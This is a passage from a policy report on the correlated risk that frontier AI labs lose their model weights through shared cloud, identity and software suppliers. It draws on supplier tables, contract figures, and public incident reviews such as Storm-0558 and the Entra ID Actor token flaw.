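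Labs with completely different defences would still tend to lose their weights together, because some intrusions are much more serious than others. Suppose that half of all intrusions reach a central system, such as one that holds signing keys, and get through to each lab's weights with probability 0.9. The other half reach something minor and get through with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.5, and the labs' defences are independent within each type of intrusion. But the chance of losing all three labs' weights is now 1% × (0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2, or 0.365%. This is nearly three times the result for a constant *r* of 0.5, and almost all of it comes from the serious intrusions. A lab can't reduce this risk much by using different settings from other labs. It would need a defence that still works after the provider's central systems are compromised.

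### The case that large providers are better defenders

A lab could avoid sharing by running its own data centres, but it might protect them less well without a large provider's security experts. Suppose three labs host their own weights, and each has an independent 5% chance of losing them to theft each year. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights in a year is then 14.3%, and the chance that all three do is 0.0125%. If they move to one shared provider with a 1% annual risk of a breach that exposes all their weights, both chances become 1%. The average number of labs losing their weights falls from 0.15 a year to 0.03, but the loss of all three becomes 80 times as likely. To keep that loss as unlikely as it was with self-hosting, the provider would need an annual risk of 0.0125%, which is 1/400 of each self-hosting lab's risk.

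Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020) write in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* that large providers often defend better than small ones. For example, an antivirus company with many users sees new malicious programs sooner. They also cite a finding that smaller financial firms suffer larger direct losses from cyber incidents than bigger ones, possibly because they spend less on security. But Geer et al. add that a large provider attracts more attacks, and that even a very good defence fails if enough people test it.

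The paper's example compares a small firm that stops 75% of attacks with a large provider that stops 99.9%. If the small firm would face one attack on its own, it is safer moving to the provider as long as the provider faces no more than 287 attacks over the same period. The provider's chance of stopping all 287 is 0.999^287, or about 75%. If the small firm would face two attacks, the limit rises to about 575. If attackers would have ignored the small firm, it is always safer on its own.

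This reasoning depends on what counts as an attack. The article mentions that the US Department of Defense receives 36 million potentially malicious emails a day, and at that rate an organisation that stopped 99.9% of attacks would not last an hour. The 99.9% figure therefore makes sense only for serious attempts. Geer and colleagues also note that the arithmetic favours the defender when an intruder has to get through several barriers in a row. Three independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts together stop 99.9%.

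For frontier labs, the better-defender argument holds up fairly well. A small company may escape notice by staying off a big platform, but a famous AI company will attract capable thieves wherever it keeps its weights. The risk from sharing depends more on how many extra attempts a provider attracts by holding several labs' weights. A provider that stops 99.9% of serious attempts and faces ten a year has about a 1% chance of a theft each year. It would have to face about 51 a year before that chance reached the 5% assumed for a lab on its own. Three labs' weights in one place are a more valuable target, but it isn't obvious that they would attract five times as many serious attempts.

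Some evidence suggests that size also makes defenders slower. Geer and colleagues cite data on 300 companies in which large firms took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to fix half of the flaws that attackers were not yet exploiting. Large firms were also slower to fix exploited flaws. But most large companies are not cloud providers, so the figures may not apply to how quickly a provider fixes a central service.

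Better defence is a good reason to rent from a large provider, but not for all the labs to rent from the same one. If three labs use separate providers, each with a 1% yearly risk, the average number that lose their weights is the same as if they shared one such provider, but a total loss, in which all three lose them, is much less likely. This works only if there are enough good providers. Suppose the second and third providers have yearly risks of 2% and 3%. Spreading the labs out then doubles the average number that lose their weights, from 0.03 to 0.06 a year, but still makes a total loss much less likely. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a total loss would be than the loss of one lab's weights.

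### Is losing three labs' weights three times as bad?

If every theft does the same amount of harm, whatever thieves have already taken, the expected harm depends only on the average number of thefts. Three labs then gain nothing by using separate, equally secure providers. Separate providers reduce the expected harm only if losing all three labs' weights is more than three times as bad as losing one lab's. If it is ten times as bad, sharing a provider more than triples the expected harm. If the first theft does all the harm, sharing cuts the expected harm to about a third, because a theft from at least one lab becomes less likely.

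The first theft arguably causes most of the harm. A thief who wants to run a frontier model, sell it or strip its safeguards needs only one. Leading models have broadly similar capabilities, so stealing a second or third would add much less to what the thief could do. Many people could also end up with copies of a single stolen model.

The opposite case is mainly about what remains after the theft. If one lab loses its weights, two others still have models that the thief doesn't. Customers who worry that attackers can now study the stolen model for weaknesses can switch to another lab's model, and a government whose companies lead the field keeps part of that lead. None of this is true if all three labs lose their weights together. The response would also be harder, because every lab would be investigating at once and none could trust the provider whose logs it needed.

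Data on ordinary breaches give this second case some support. According to figures that Geer and colleagues take from the security firms RiskRecon and Cyentia, the median incident at a single organisation cost $77,200, while the median incident that spread to others cost $999,500, about 13 times as much. Incidents that spread affected about eight downstream organisations for each original victim, so the cost per organisation, counting the original victim, was roughly 1.4 times as high. The gap was wider at the 95th percentile, where an incident cost $16 million at a single organisation and $417 million when it spread, 26 times as much. But incidents that spread may differ from the others in many ways, including the size of the company where they start, and the cost of ordinary breaches is a poor guide to what somebody could do with a stolen AI model.

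A lab may suffer less from a theft if its rivals' weights are stolen too. Böhme and colleagues note that the public may react more harshly to a firm that is the first or only one in its industry to be breached. A lab that loses its weights along with everyone else can blame the provider, and no competitor gains an advantage by having kept its weights safe. So labs might have a private reason to share a provider even if a joint loss would be worse for the public.

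How much worse it is to lose several labs' models than one probably depends on the kind of harm. For misuse by criminals, the first stolen model is likely to matter much more than the next two. For competition between states, the second and third thefts could matter more than the first, because they remove whatever advantage was left. Even then, self-hosting leads to less expected harm than sharing a provider only if losing all three labs' weights is more than about 15 times as bad as losing one lab's. This assumes that three self-hosting labs each face a 5% risk, that three labs sharing a provider face a 1% risk of losing everything together, and that losing two labs' weights is twice as bad as losing one lab's.

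## Which suppliers the leading labs share, and what happened when they failed

OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computers from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that specialises in AI chips. If each lab keeps its best model's weights with all four, an intrusion at any one provider exposes both labs, which was the worst case in the calculation above. Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (the maker of the Grok models, now part of SpaceX) have their own large data centres and share less. Outsiders can work out fairly well who rents from whom, but the labs publish very little about where they keep their weights.

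### Who rents from whom

The table shows the labs' suppliers in early December 2026, as far as company announcements, filings and press reports disclose them. The last column lists the platforms through which cloud companies resell each lab's models to their customers. Amazon's is called Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI and Microsoft's is Foundry.

| Lab | Training | Serving | Other rented capacity, purpose unclear | Resale |
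|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave | Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | | Foundry, Bedrock; Vertex AI for open-weight models at least |
| Anthropic | Amazon (main partner), Google | Amazon, Google, CoreWeave | Microsoft, SpaceX, Akamai | Bedrock, Vertex AI, Foundry |
| Google DeepMind | Google's own | Google's own | | Vertex AI |
| Meta | Mostly its own | Mostly its own | CoreWeave, Google | All three, for models with published weights |
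| xAI | SpaceX's own | SpaceX's own | Oracle | Foundry |
| Microsoft | Mostly its own | Mostly its own | CoreWeave | Foundry |

Anthropic's row has the best evidence because the company went public in November 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. In a funding announcement earlier that year, reposted by its investor GIC, Anthropic called Amazon Web Services its "primary cloud provider and training partner". It also described Claude as the first frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds, and said it had signed a deal for chips in two SpaceX data centres, Colossus 1 and 2.

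The Next Web's *CoreWeave signs multi-year Anthropic deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic's main training runs use Amazon's own Trainium chips, in a cluster called Project Rainier that spans several American sites. It describes the CoreWeave machines as being for serving models. CoreWeave's announcement (2026) mentions both developing and deploying Claude, so Anthropic may also do some training there.

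OpenAI's own announcements are the main source for which suppliers it uses to train its models and which it uses to serve them. In November 2025 it said it would use Amazon for both, and earlier that year it had added Google to the companies that help run ChatGPT. Resale is harder to establish. According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell OpenAI's GPT models. But some GPT models have open weights, which anyone can download, so a thief has no reason to steal them. Meta's Llama models also have open weights, so Meta's presence on three resale platforms matters less than it seems to.

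CoreWeave said in April 2026 that, with Anthropic as a customer, nine of the ten leading AI model providers used its platform. The Next Web's list of its customers includes Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The count is the company's own, and a lab that rents a few chips for experiments presumably counts the same as one that serves its best model there. Still, the figure shows that labs share suppliers other than the three hyperscalers. CoreWeave began in 2017 as a cryptocurrency miner and has had much less time than the hyperscalers to build up its defences.

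### The size of the contracts

| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Value not public |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $38 billion over seven years (November 2025), plus $100 billion over eight years (February 2026) |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | $250 billion (October 2025) |
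| Oracle | | About $300 billion over five years (press reports, September 2025) |
| CoreWeave | "Multibillion-dollar" (April 2026) | Up to $22.4 billion (2025) |

Anthropic's three minimums come from the amended prospectus of 2 November, as reported in Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The vaguer description of CoreWeave's deal comes from an interview with its chief executive, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The OpenAI figures, apart from Oracle's, come from company announcements at the dates shown, and the companies may have renegotiated since. These figures may also be the most that OpenAI expected to spend, whereas Anthropic's are the least that it must pay.

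The three minimums add up to $276.2 billion, about 31% of Anthropic's $895.4 billion in total commitments for computing and infrastructure. Some of the rest may never be spent. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic, Amended* that about $213.8 billion of the total is for arrangements that can be terminated or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build.

These numbers go out of date quickly. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relayed figures that Reuters saw in a draft of the prospectus in September, when Anthropic's commitments were $111.1 billion to Google and $31.4 billion to Microsoft. Five weeks later they were 9% and 43% higher. Press estimates vary even more. A report in May put Anthropic's Google deal at $200 billion over five years. Part of the difference may be a further purchase of Google's AI chips for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic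 values at $125 billion to $150 billion and leaves out of its table of obligations.

Contracts like these make it expensive for a lab to leave a provider it no longer trusts. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Sean reports that it can cancel the Amazon contract only after a material breach that Amazon fails to fix. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only for Microsoft's breach, or in stages for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. A break-in at Amazon would therefore free Anthropic from its minimum only if it was also a material breach that Amazon left unfixed. Anthropic could still move its weights elsewhere, but it would be paying for machines it no longer used. This lock-in differs from the lock-in to Windows in 2003 because it rests on signed contracts and on a shortage of chips, which makes it harder to find another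 provider.

Anthropic also relies on Amazon and Google for sales. The share of its revenue that came through their clouds rose from 11% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙), a Chinese account of a Reuters story on the draft prospectus. Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar. For the first nine months of 2026, *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) gives 48%, from the version filed on 26 October, while *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives about 44%, from the final prospectus, which is the better source. On either figure, Anthropic could not withdraw Claude from these platforms after a security scare without putting nearly half of its revenue at risk.

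The major cloud providers also depend on the labs. Idaho Business Review's *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters story, cites a press report that Anthropic and OpenAI account for more than half of the $2 trillion in future business that customers have contracted with these providers. Reuters could not verify the report. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* puts the share at roughly half and names the providers as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. If these figures are roughly right, the two labs have a good deal of bargaining power over security. Customers this large may find it worth pressing for better protection even though their rivals would also benefit.

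### Where the weights are

A lab that contracts for computing may use the machines to serve its best model, serve an older one, generate training data or run small experiments that it deletes the same week. Only some of these uses put valuable model weights on the provider's equipment, so a contract alone doesn't show that such weights are there.

Resale is a better clue to where a lab's weights are stored, because a model can't answer requests without them, but even resale arrangements differ. According to Amazon's Bedrock documentation, Amazon copies each lab's model into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates, with one account per lab in each region. The labs can't access these accounts, which protects customers by keeping their prompts from the labs. But one Amazon team controls the accounts that hold several competing labs' models, so an intruder with that team's permissions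 might reach more than one of them.

Microsoft began selling Claude through Foundry in November 2025 on different terms. Anthropic's documentation at the time said that the models ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, which Anthropic largely rents, while Microsoft handled access and billing. Under that arrangement, a break-in at Foundry might have exposed customers' accounts but would not have brought the intruder close to the model weights. A tick for Foundry in a table of shared suppliers is therefore much weaker evidence of a theft risk than a tick for Bedrock. The two companies may have changed the arrangement since, particularly as Anthropic's large contract with Microsoft only started in November 2026.

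None of the six labs seems to have published which models it keeps with which provider, or who holds the encryption keys at each. Those two facts would be more useful than all the contract figures for judging how much of the sharing is dangerous. There are decent security reasons for keeping them private, since a list of where the weights are stored would help a thief.

Outsiders can't rely on company filings to find every supplier. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings to the American financial regulator. It counted eighteen relationships, treating an investment and a supply contract with the same partner as two, and found only four in which both sides named each other. Akamai, a company best known for speeding up websites, disclosed a contract with Anthropic worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't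 name Akamai. Alphabet, Google's parent, calls its counterparty "a private company". The CoreWeave deal appears in neither side's filings and became public through a CoreWeave press release. Companies decide what to disclose by its importance to investors, so filings could omit a contract that is too small to matter to Microsoft's shareholders but puts a copy of a frontier model on another company's servers.

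Subletting can also hide a lab's dependence on a supplier. Microsoft provided about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, according to The Next Web, and passes some CoreWeave capacity on to other customers. A lab that has signed only with Microsoft may therefore be running on machines in a CoreWeave building and relying on CoreWeave's technicians and management software. The lab presumably knows this, but a regulator or insurer adding up the labs' exposure to CoreWeave from the published contracts would miss it.

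### Landlords that compete with their tenants

Amazon and Google sell AI models that compete with Claude, and they are also among Anthropic's largest shareholders. Lichtenberg gives their stakes at the start of trading as 14.6% and 13.4%. Their shares carry almost no voting rights and belong to a class that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as held mainly by strategic business partners. In the final prospectus, Anthropic says its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It warns that they may put their own computing needs first and may learn things about its operations that help their competing products.

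These warnings concern prices, chips and business plans. A cloud company that copied a tenant's weights would be going much further. If caught, it would probably lose most of its other customers, and Amazon and Google would also damage a company in which each holds shares worth well over $100 billion. Rivalry gives more reason to worry about individual employees, who might be tempted even when their employer is not, and about what happens when a provider and a lab part on bad terms.

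SpaceX, which makes Grok, is the clearest case of a rival renting computing capacity to a lab. Cape Fear Advisors put Anthropic's payments under its two agreements with SpaceX at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can leave on 90 days' notice. If either did, Anthropic would have to make sure that no usable copy of its model weights remained on SpaceX's machines.

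A lab that owns its data centres is less exposed to other companies, but it still shares risk with rivals if it rents space to them. Google DeepMind doesn't rent data centres from other companies for Gemini, as far as anyone has announced. But Google holds or may hold weights for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so a deep enough break-in at Google might reach their models as well as its own. How deep depends on how well Google separates Gemini's systems from the ones it rents out, which outsiders can't judge. Microsoft and SpaceX are in a similar position. Meta arguably shares the least, but it has commitments to CoreWeave that The Next Web puts at about $35 billion in total.

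### Who checks the sign-ins

Identity providers have to be tracked separately from cloud providers, because a lab can use one company's machines and another's sign-in service. OpenAI has disclosed the most about its identity provider. In its 2024 outline of security for its research systems, OpenAI said it had built the systems' identity layer on Microsoft's Entra ID and connected it to its own internal controls. Microsoft also uses Entra ID for its own staff, and the two are the only labs of the six publicly known to have shared an identity provider. OpenAI has since expanded to several clouds, and whether Entra ID is still the base for all of them in late 2026 is not public.

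For customer sign-in, OpenAI uses software from a different company, Ory. Somebody who broke customer sign-in could take over ChatGPT accounts and read private conversations, but this would not let them sign in as a researcher. News reports about "OpenAI's login provider" can easily confuse the customer system with the staff system, and only a breach of the staff system could help an intruder reach the model weights.

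Google runs its own identity service and also sells it to others. There seems to be no public statement of which company, if any, verifies the identity of the staff and programs that can reach the model weights at Anthropic, Meta or xAI. Each lab might use Entra ID, Google's service, a specialist such as Okta, or a system it built itself. Job adverts give hints, but a "Sign in with Google" button on a lab's website is for customers and doesn't indicate what employees use.

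Labs that share a cloud also share something close to an identity provider, whatever they use for sign-in, because each cloud company has its own system for deciding which requests to accept. Anthropic's engineers may first prove their identity to another company, but when one of their programs asks Amazon for a stored file, Amazon's system exchanges that proof for its own temporary credentials and checks them. OpenAI's programs on Amazon depend on the same system. A lab can therefore use an unusual sign-in provider and still share its rivals' exposure to a flaw in Amazon's access checks.

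### Outages as evidence of hidden sharing

A supplier's failure sometimes reveals that a company depends on it in ways no contract announcement mentions. Early on 20 October 2025, American time, an automated system at Amazon left a database service in northern Virginia without a valid internet address. Programs could no longer find the database, and the problem spread to the many other Amazon services that use it and lasted for most of the day. Perplexity, an AI search company, went down, and its chief executive publicly blamed Amazon.

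Amazon warned that some worldwide functions were also failing because they depended on the Virginia site, including changes to the permissions of users and programs. A lab with all its machines in Oregon or Ireland could have had difficulty withdrawing an employee's access that day, even though it might have believed that it had nothing in Virginia. Permission changes go through the control plane described in the first section, which is shared more widely than a customer would guess from the location of its own servers.

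A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 disrupted both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, along with the social network X, which belongs to the same group as xAI. Cloudflare relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out malicious requests. A change to the permissions on one of its databases roughly doubled the size of a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file exceeded a limit in the software that read it, the software crashed, and visitors got error messages for several hours.

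OpenAI and Anthropic both use Cloudflare, a link that comparing their computing contracts would not have revealed. Cloudflare handles traffic on its way to the labs, so an intruder there might be able to read passwords or conversations as they passed through. A single breach could therefore compromise the privacy of both labs' customers. The shared risk of model theft is fairly minor, because the weights stay on the servers behind Cloudflare.

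In an earlier failure, one supplier's service went down because it depended on another supplier. On 12 June 2025 Google's cloud went down for several hours. A Cloudflare storage service also failed, because it kept part of its data with an outside cloud provider that had gone down. OpenAI reported sign-in problems the same day. A customer that bought from both Google and Cloudflare to avoid depending on either would have seen both fail together. "Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service" warned about this situation in 2014.

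Outages reveal only some shared suppliers, because a dependence shows only when the customer has no working substitute. A lab that keeps a second copy of its model with another provider may keep running through an outage that stops its rivals. It would then look independent of the failed provider, even though its weights are stored with both and a thief could try to steal them from either.

### Breaches at vendors that several labs use

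Labs also buy from many smaller companies, whose security is often weaker than a hyperscaler's. Four incidents in 2025 and 2026 show what intruders got from these suppliers.

Mixpanel sells software that records how people use a website. In November 2025 an intruder got into part of its systems and exported data that included records about OpenAI's customers, mainly programmers who pay to use its models in their own products. OpenAI said the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but not conversations, passwords or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel. The information would help someone write convincing fraudulent emails. Mixpanel had no access to model weights, so the breach could not have exposed them directly.

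LiteLLM is a free program that lets a developer send requests to many companies' models in the same format. The project used a security scanner that attackers had tampered with, and in March 2026 this let them publish new versions of LiteLLM that searched users' computers for passwords and keys. The package site removed those versions within hours. Because LiteLLM connects to many companies' models, its users tend to have keys for several AI services on one machine. A thief can use such a key to send requests to a model at the owner's expense, but not to access the files that make up the model.

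The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and mark training material for AI labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all been customers. Mercor said it was one of thousands of organisations affected. Hackers claimed to have taken several terabytes of data from the company, including source code and contractors' records. Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor while investigating.

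Of the four, Mercor comes closest to the risk this report examines, because a single intrusion at a shared supplier threatened confidential material from several competing labs. The material described how labs train their models, such as the tasks they set and the standards they use to mark the answers. It could help a rival improve its own model, though the rival would still need to pay for the training. One breach has therefore plausibly already exposed several labs' training methods, on a modest scale.

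In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a popular free set of tools for building web applications. As with LiteLLM, the added code searched for credentials on the computers of developers who installed it. OpenAI said the code had reached two employees' devices and the attackers had taken a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories those employees could open. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or the systems that run its products. It replaced the certificates that let computers recognise its apps as genuine, because the attackers could have accessed them, and told Mac users to update their apps.

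The TanStack attack got further into a frontier lab than the Mixpanel one, through a package that many other companies also install. That is a monoculture in almost the 2003 sense. The damage at OpenAI was presumably limited because the two employees' accounts could open only some of its code. Stolen credentials might have been a first step towards model weights if the accounts had had access to more, or if OpenAI had been slower to cancel them.

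None of these companies reported stolen weights, and no public case involves the weights of more than one lab. The breached vendors mostly held customer lists, code and training material, so their breaches did not directly test whether a shared supplier could lose several labs' models. Of the shared suppliers, only the cloud companies and a few specialist hosts like CoreWeave hold the weights, and the best evidence about them comes from flaws and break-ins in their identity services.

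## How one flaw in an identity service can open every customer's account

Microsoft's Entra ID checks sign-ins for a very large number of organisations, using the same software and signing keys for many of them. Whenever software receives a token, it should run a few checks that keep one customer's users out of another customer's files. In 2023 intruders got past these checks with a stolen key, and in 2025 a researcher found an old Microsoft interface that skipped one of the checks.

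### The checks that keep tenants apart

A signature lets any server check for itself whether a token is valid. As Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains, the identity provider doesn't have to send every service an up-to-date list of valid tokens. But a service cannot distinguish a token the provider issued from one a thief made with the provider's key.

Besides the signature, a service should check which tenant the token comes from, which service it is for and when it expires. Checking the intended service stops a calendar token from opening a file store, and checking the expiry time limits how long a thief can use a copied token. Only the tenant check stops one customer's token from opening another customer's account.

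One key can sign tokens for many tenants, so a token from a florist's tenant can have as valid a signature as a token from a frontier lab's tenant. The service therefore has to compare the tenant in the token with the tenant that owns the data, and refuse the request if they differ. A programmer can leave out this check without noticing, because the service still works for everyone who requests their own data and fails only when someone tries a token from the wrong tenant.

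These checks all rely on the signature, so they are not independent. A thief who has the signing key can fill in whatever tenant, service and expiry time the other checks require.

A careful customer can do little about a stolen key or a missing tenant check. Most of a customer's protections work at sign-in, where they help Entra ID decide whether to issue a token. These include passwords, second factors and Microsoft's Conditional Access (rules that a customer sets, such as allowing only company computers). A forger never signs in and so bypasses them all. The storage service still checks the user's role, but the forger can impersonate someone with the right one. The customer controls only the checks in programs it writes itself, so it can't add a missing check to Microsoft's email or storage service, which Microsoft writes and runs.

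### The stolen signing key of 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged tokens to read email at 22 organisations. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. The review ties the group to the Chinese government. The security industry also links the group to a 2011 theft from RSA, a company whose devices generated sign-in codes for tens of millions of people, so the 2023 intrusion was probably not its first attack on a shared identity supplier.

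Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as personal Outlook.com addresses. Microsoft uses different keys for companies and governments and manages them in a separate system, so a consumer key should not work for an organisation's accounts.

The key should also have been out of use by 2023. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but postponed this because it had trouble strengthening the consumer system. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process. Stopping avoided another outage but left customers more exposed to theft. Microsoft also had no automatic warning about old keys.

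The key opened government mailboxes because of a flaw unrelated to its age. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces this flaw to September 2018, when the company began to publish its consumer and business public keys in one shared list for applications that served both kinds of customer. These applications now had to check that a token was signed with the right kind of key for the account, as well as that the signature was genuine. Microsoft documented this requirement but did not add the check to the ready-made code that it gave developers for validating tokens. The developers of its email system switched to the shared list in 2022 and wrongly assumed that this code checked everything. From then on, the email system would accept a token for a business account that was signed with a consumer key.

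The stolen key and the missing check together gave the group access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively, weighing the information it wanted against the chance of detection. Besides the 22 organisations, Microsoft identified 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

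The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security team saw unusual access to the department's mail on 15 June 2023, and the next day a detection rule the team had written produced several alerts. The rule looked for unexpected programs opening mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had given false alarms before, but the team investigated and called Microsoft on 16 June.

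Microsoft at first suspected stolen passwords or compromised devices. It didn't work out until about 26 June that somebody was signing tokens with a Microsoft key, which it invalidated at around the same time. Once Microsoft had stopped using the key, any further use had to come from the intruders, which helped Microsoft identify their targets. Victims without the premium licence could do little investigating themselves. Microsoft later turned on the extra logging for them, but it had no such records from before.

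How Storm-0558 got the key is still unclear. Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses, but the Board found in March 2024 that the company still did not know. In September 2023, Microsoft had named a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved after a failure, as the most probable source. It issued a correction the following March, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis remained that operational errors let the key out of the protected signing system, and that the group then reached it through an engineer's account. The Board also considered it unresolved whether the group had obtained other keys. If it had, replacing the key known to be stolen would not protect customers against the others.

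### The Actor token flaw of 2025

In July 2025, Dutch security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw that gave wider access and did not require a stolen signing key. He found it while preparing conference talks about Actor tokens, which Microsoft's services used to contact one another on a user's behalf. Microsoft had not documented these tokens publicly. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema argues that they should never have existed.

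An ordinary token represents one user or program and usually lasts little more than an hour, but an Actor token could let a service act as anyone in a tenant for 24 hours. Entra ID did not log that it had issued one, nobody could cancel it early, and Conditional Access rules did not apply to it. The service using it also added an unsigned statement naming the user it was acting for.

Those weaknesses would have been serious even inside a single tenant. A flaw in Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing users, roles and settings in Entra ID, exposed other tenants too. The interface accepted Actor tokens without properly checking that they came from the tenant whose data was being requested. Mollema discovered this in his own test tenants, when the interface accepted a token he had expected it to reject.

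The flaw would have let Mollema act as any user in nearly any other organisation's tenant, including as a Global Administrator, who can change almost anything there. He estimated that an attacker with one Actor token could have gathered, within minutes, the information needed to compromise most of the world's tenants. He expected Microsoft's own tenant to be among the first compromised.

Microsoft's national clouds, which are separate versions of its service for particular countries or governments, were probably the exceptions. They have their own signing keys, so they would probably have rejected a token from the public cloud, though Mollema could not test this. He thought customers within the same national cloud were probably exposed to one another. If he is right, separate keys limited the flaw's reach even though the software was the same. Forrest's randomised programs relied on a similar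 idea.

Mollema reported the flaw to Microsoft on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft repaired it worldwide on 17 July. Because the service is central, that one repair protected every customer. On 6 August, Microsoft also restricted who could obtain Actor tokens for the old interface. It published the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, and Mollema described it in detail on 17 September. Practical 365's *Death by Token* calls the delay between repair and disclosure reasonable because Microsoft needed to confirm that the repair worked.

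OpenCVE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025) records an initial severity score of 9.0 out of 10 for the flaw. On 18 September, the day after Mollema's article, Microsoft changed its rating of the attack from difficult to easy, according to the change history in *CVE-2025-55241* (2025). The official entry, MITRE's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the maximum score of 10. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted in TechSpot's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*, called the flaw "the most impactful vulnerability you can find in an identity provider".

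A victim would have had very little evidence to investigate. Entra ID did not log requests for Actor tokens, and any such records would have been in the attacker's tenant. Azure AD Graph did not log individual requests either, except in a limited trial that Mollema had not seen in any tenant. An attacker could therefore have read a list of users, their roles and the organisation's security settings without leaving a trace in the victim's tenant.

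An attacker's changes would usually have left a record, but they would have appeared to come from one of the victim's own administrators. Mollema found that the record combined the administrator's address with the name of a Microsoft service, an oddity that defenders could search for. Few people would have known to look for it before he published his finding.

Microsoft detected no abuse of the flaw in its internal records, according to Mollema. This is some evidence that nobody abused it, because Microsoft can see activity that its customers can't. In 2023, only Microsoft could identify most of Storm-0558's victims. But outsiders can't check the finding, and it depends on how detailed the records are and how far back they go. Microsoft has said it no longer had the logs that might have shown how Storm-0558 took the signing key. There also seems to be no public account of how long Azure AD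 Graph accepted tokens from the wrong tenant.

### What the two cases mean for a lab

Storm-0558 broke into and read a limited number of accounts. The Actor token flaw has no known victims, but it would have given an intruder far more power over each tenant. Nobody has reported that either the intrusion or the flaw exposed a frontier lab's model weights.

A lab that used Exchange Online in the spring of 2023 could not have kept Storm-0558 out of its mail. Its model weights were better protected, because the group could have reached them with the stolen key only if the storage service or the lab's own software had made the same mistake as the email system. The lab could at least have avoided that mistake in its own software. The Cyber Safety Review Board warned that applications written by other companies might also have trusted the consumer key, either because they were meant to serve consumer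 accounts or because they did not validate tokens properly.

Storm-0558 entered only 22 organisations out of an enormous number that it could have entered, perhaps to avoid attention. That small number is not very reassuring for AI labs, because a thief who wanted only frontier models would have fewer than 22 targets. Such a thief could be just as selective and still steal from every lab that uses the same identity service.

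The Actor token flaw exposed customers however much they spent on their own security. OpenAI had built the identity layer of its research systems on Entra ID, so it depended on Microsoft to find and fix the flaw. Using another company to check employees' sign-ins would not have fully protected a lab that rented machines from Azure, because an Entra ID tenant controls those machines and a Global Administrator can grant themselves rights over them. A lab that kept its weights on Amazon's or Google's machines could also have been at risk if its engineers used Entra ID to sign in there.

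A flaw like this makes several labs' losses likely to coincide. The same missing check exposed each lab's Entra ID tenant, so in terms of control of the tenants, the flaw was close to the serious kind of intrusion in the earlier illustration. An attacker's chance of reaching the weights could be much lower, depending on what else protected them.

The State Department's experience suggests that a customer's monitoring can limit the damage even when the customer can't stop a forged token. Its team noticed what the intruders did with their access. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, later recreated this part of the intrusion and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the mailbox log. Similar monitoring would have missed someone who only read data through Azure AD Graph, because customers normally had no log of that activity to watch.

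### Why Russian intelligence matters

Like China's state hackers, Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, has forged sign-in tokens. It did so in the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which the American government publicly attributed to it in April 2021. The SVR hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network-management software, then chose some of the organisations that had installed the updates for further attack. At several of these, it stole the secret that the organisation's own sign-in server used to confirm employees' identities to Microsoft's cloud. The SVR could then forge tokens that the cloud accepted as genuine.

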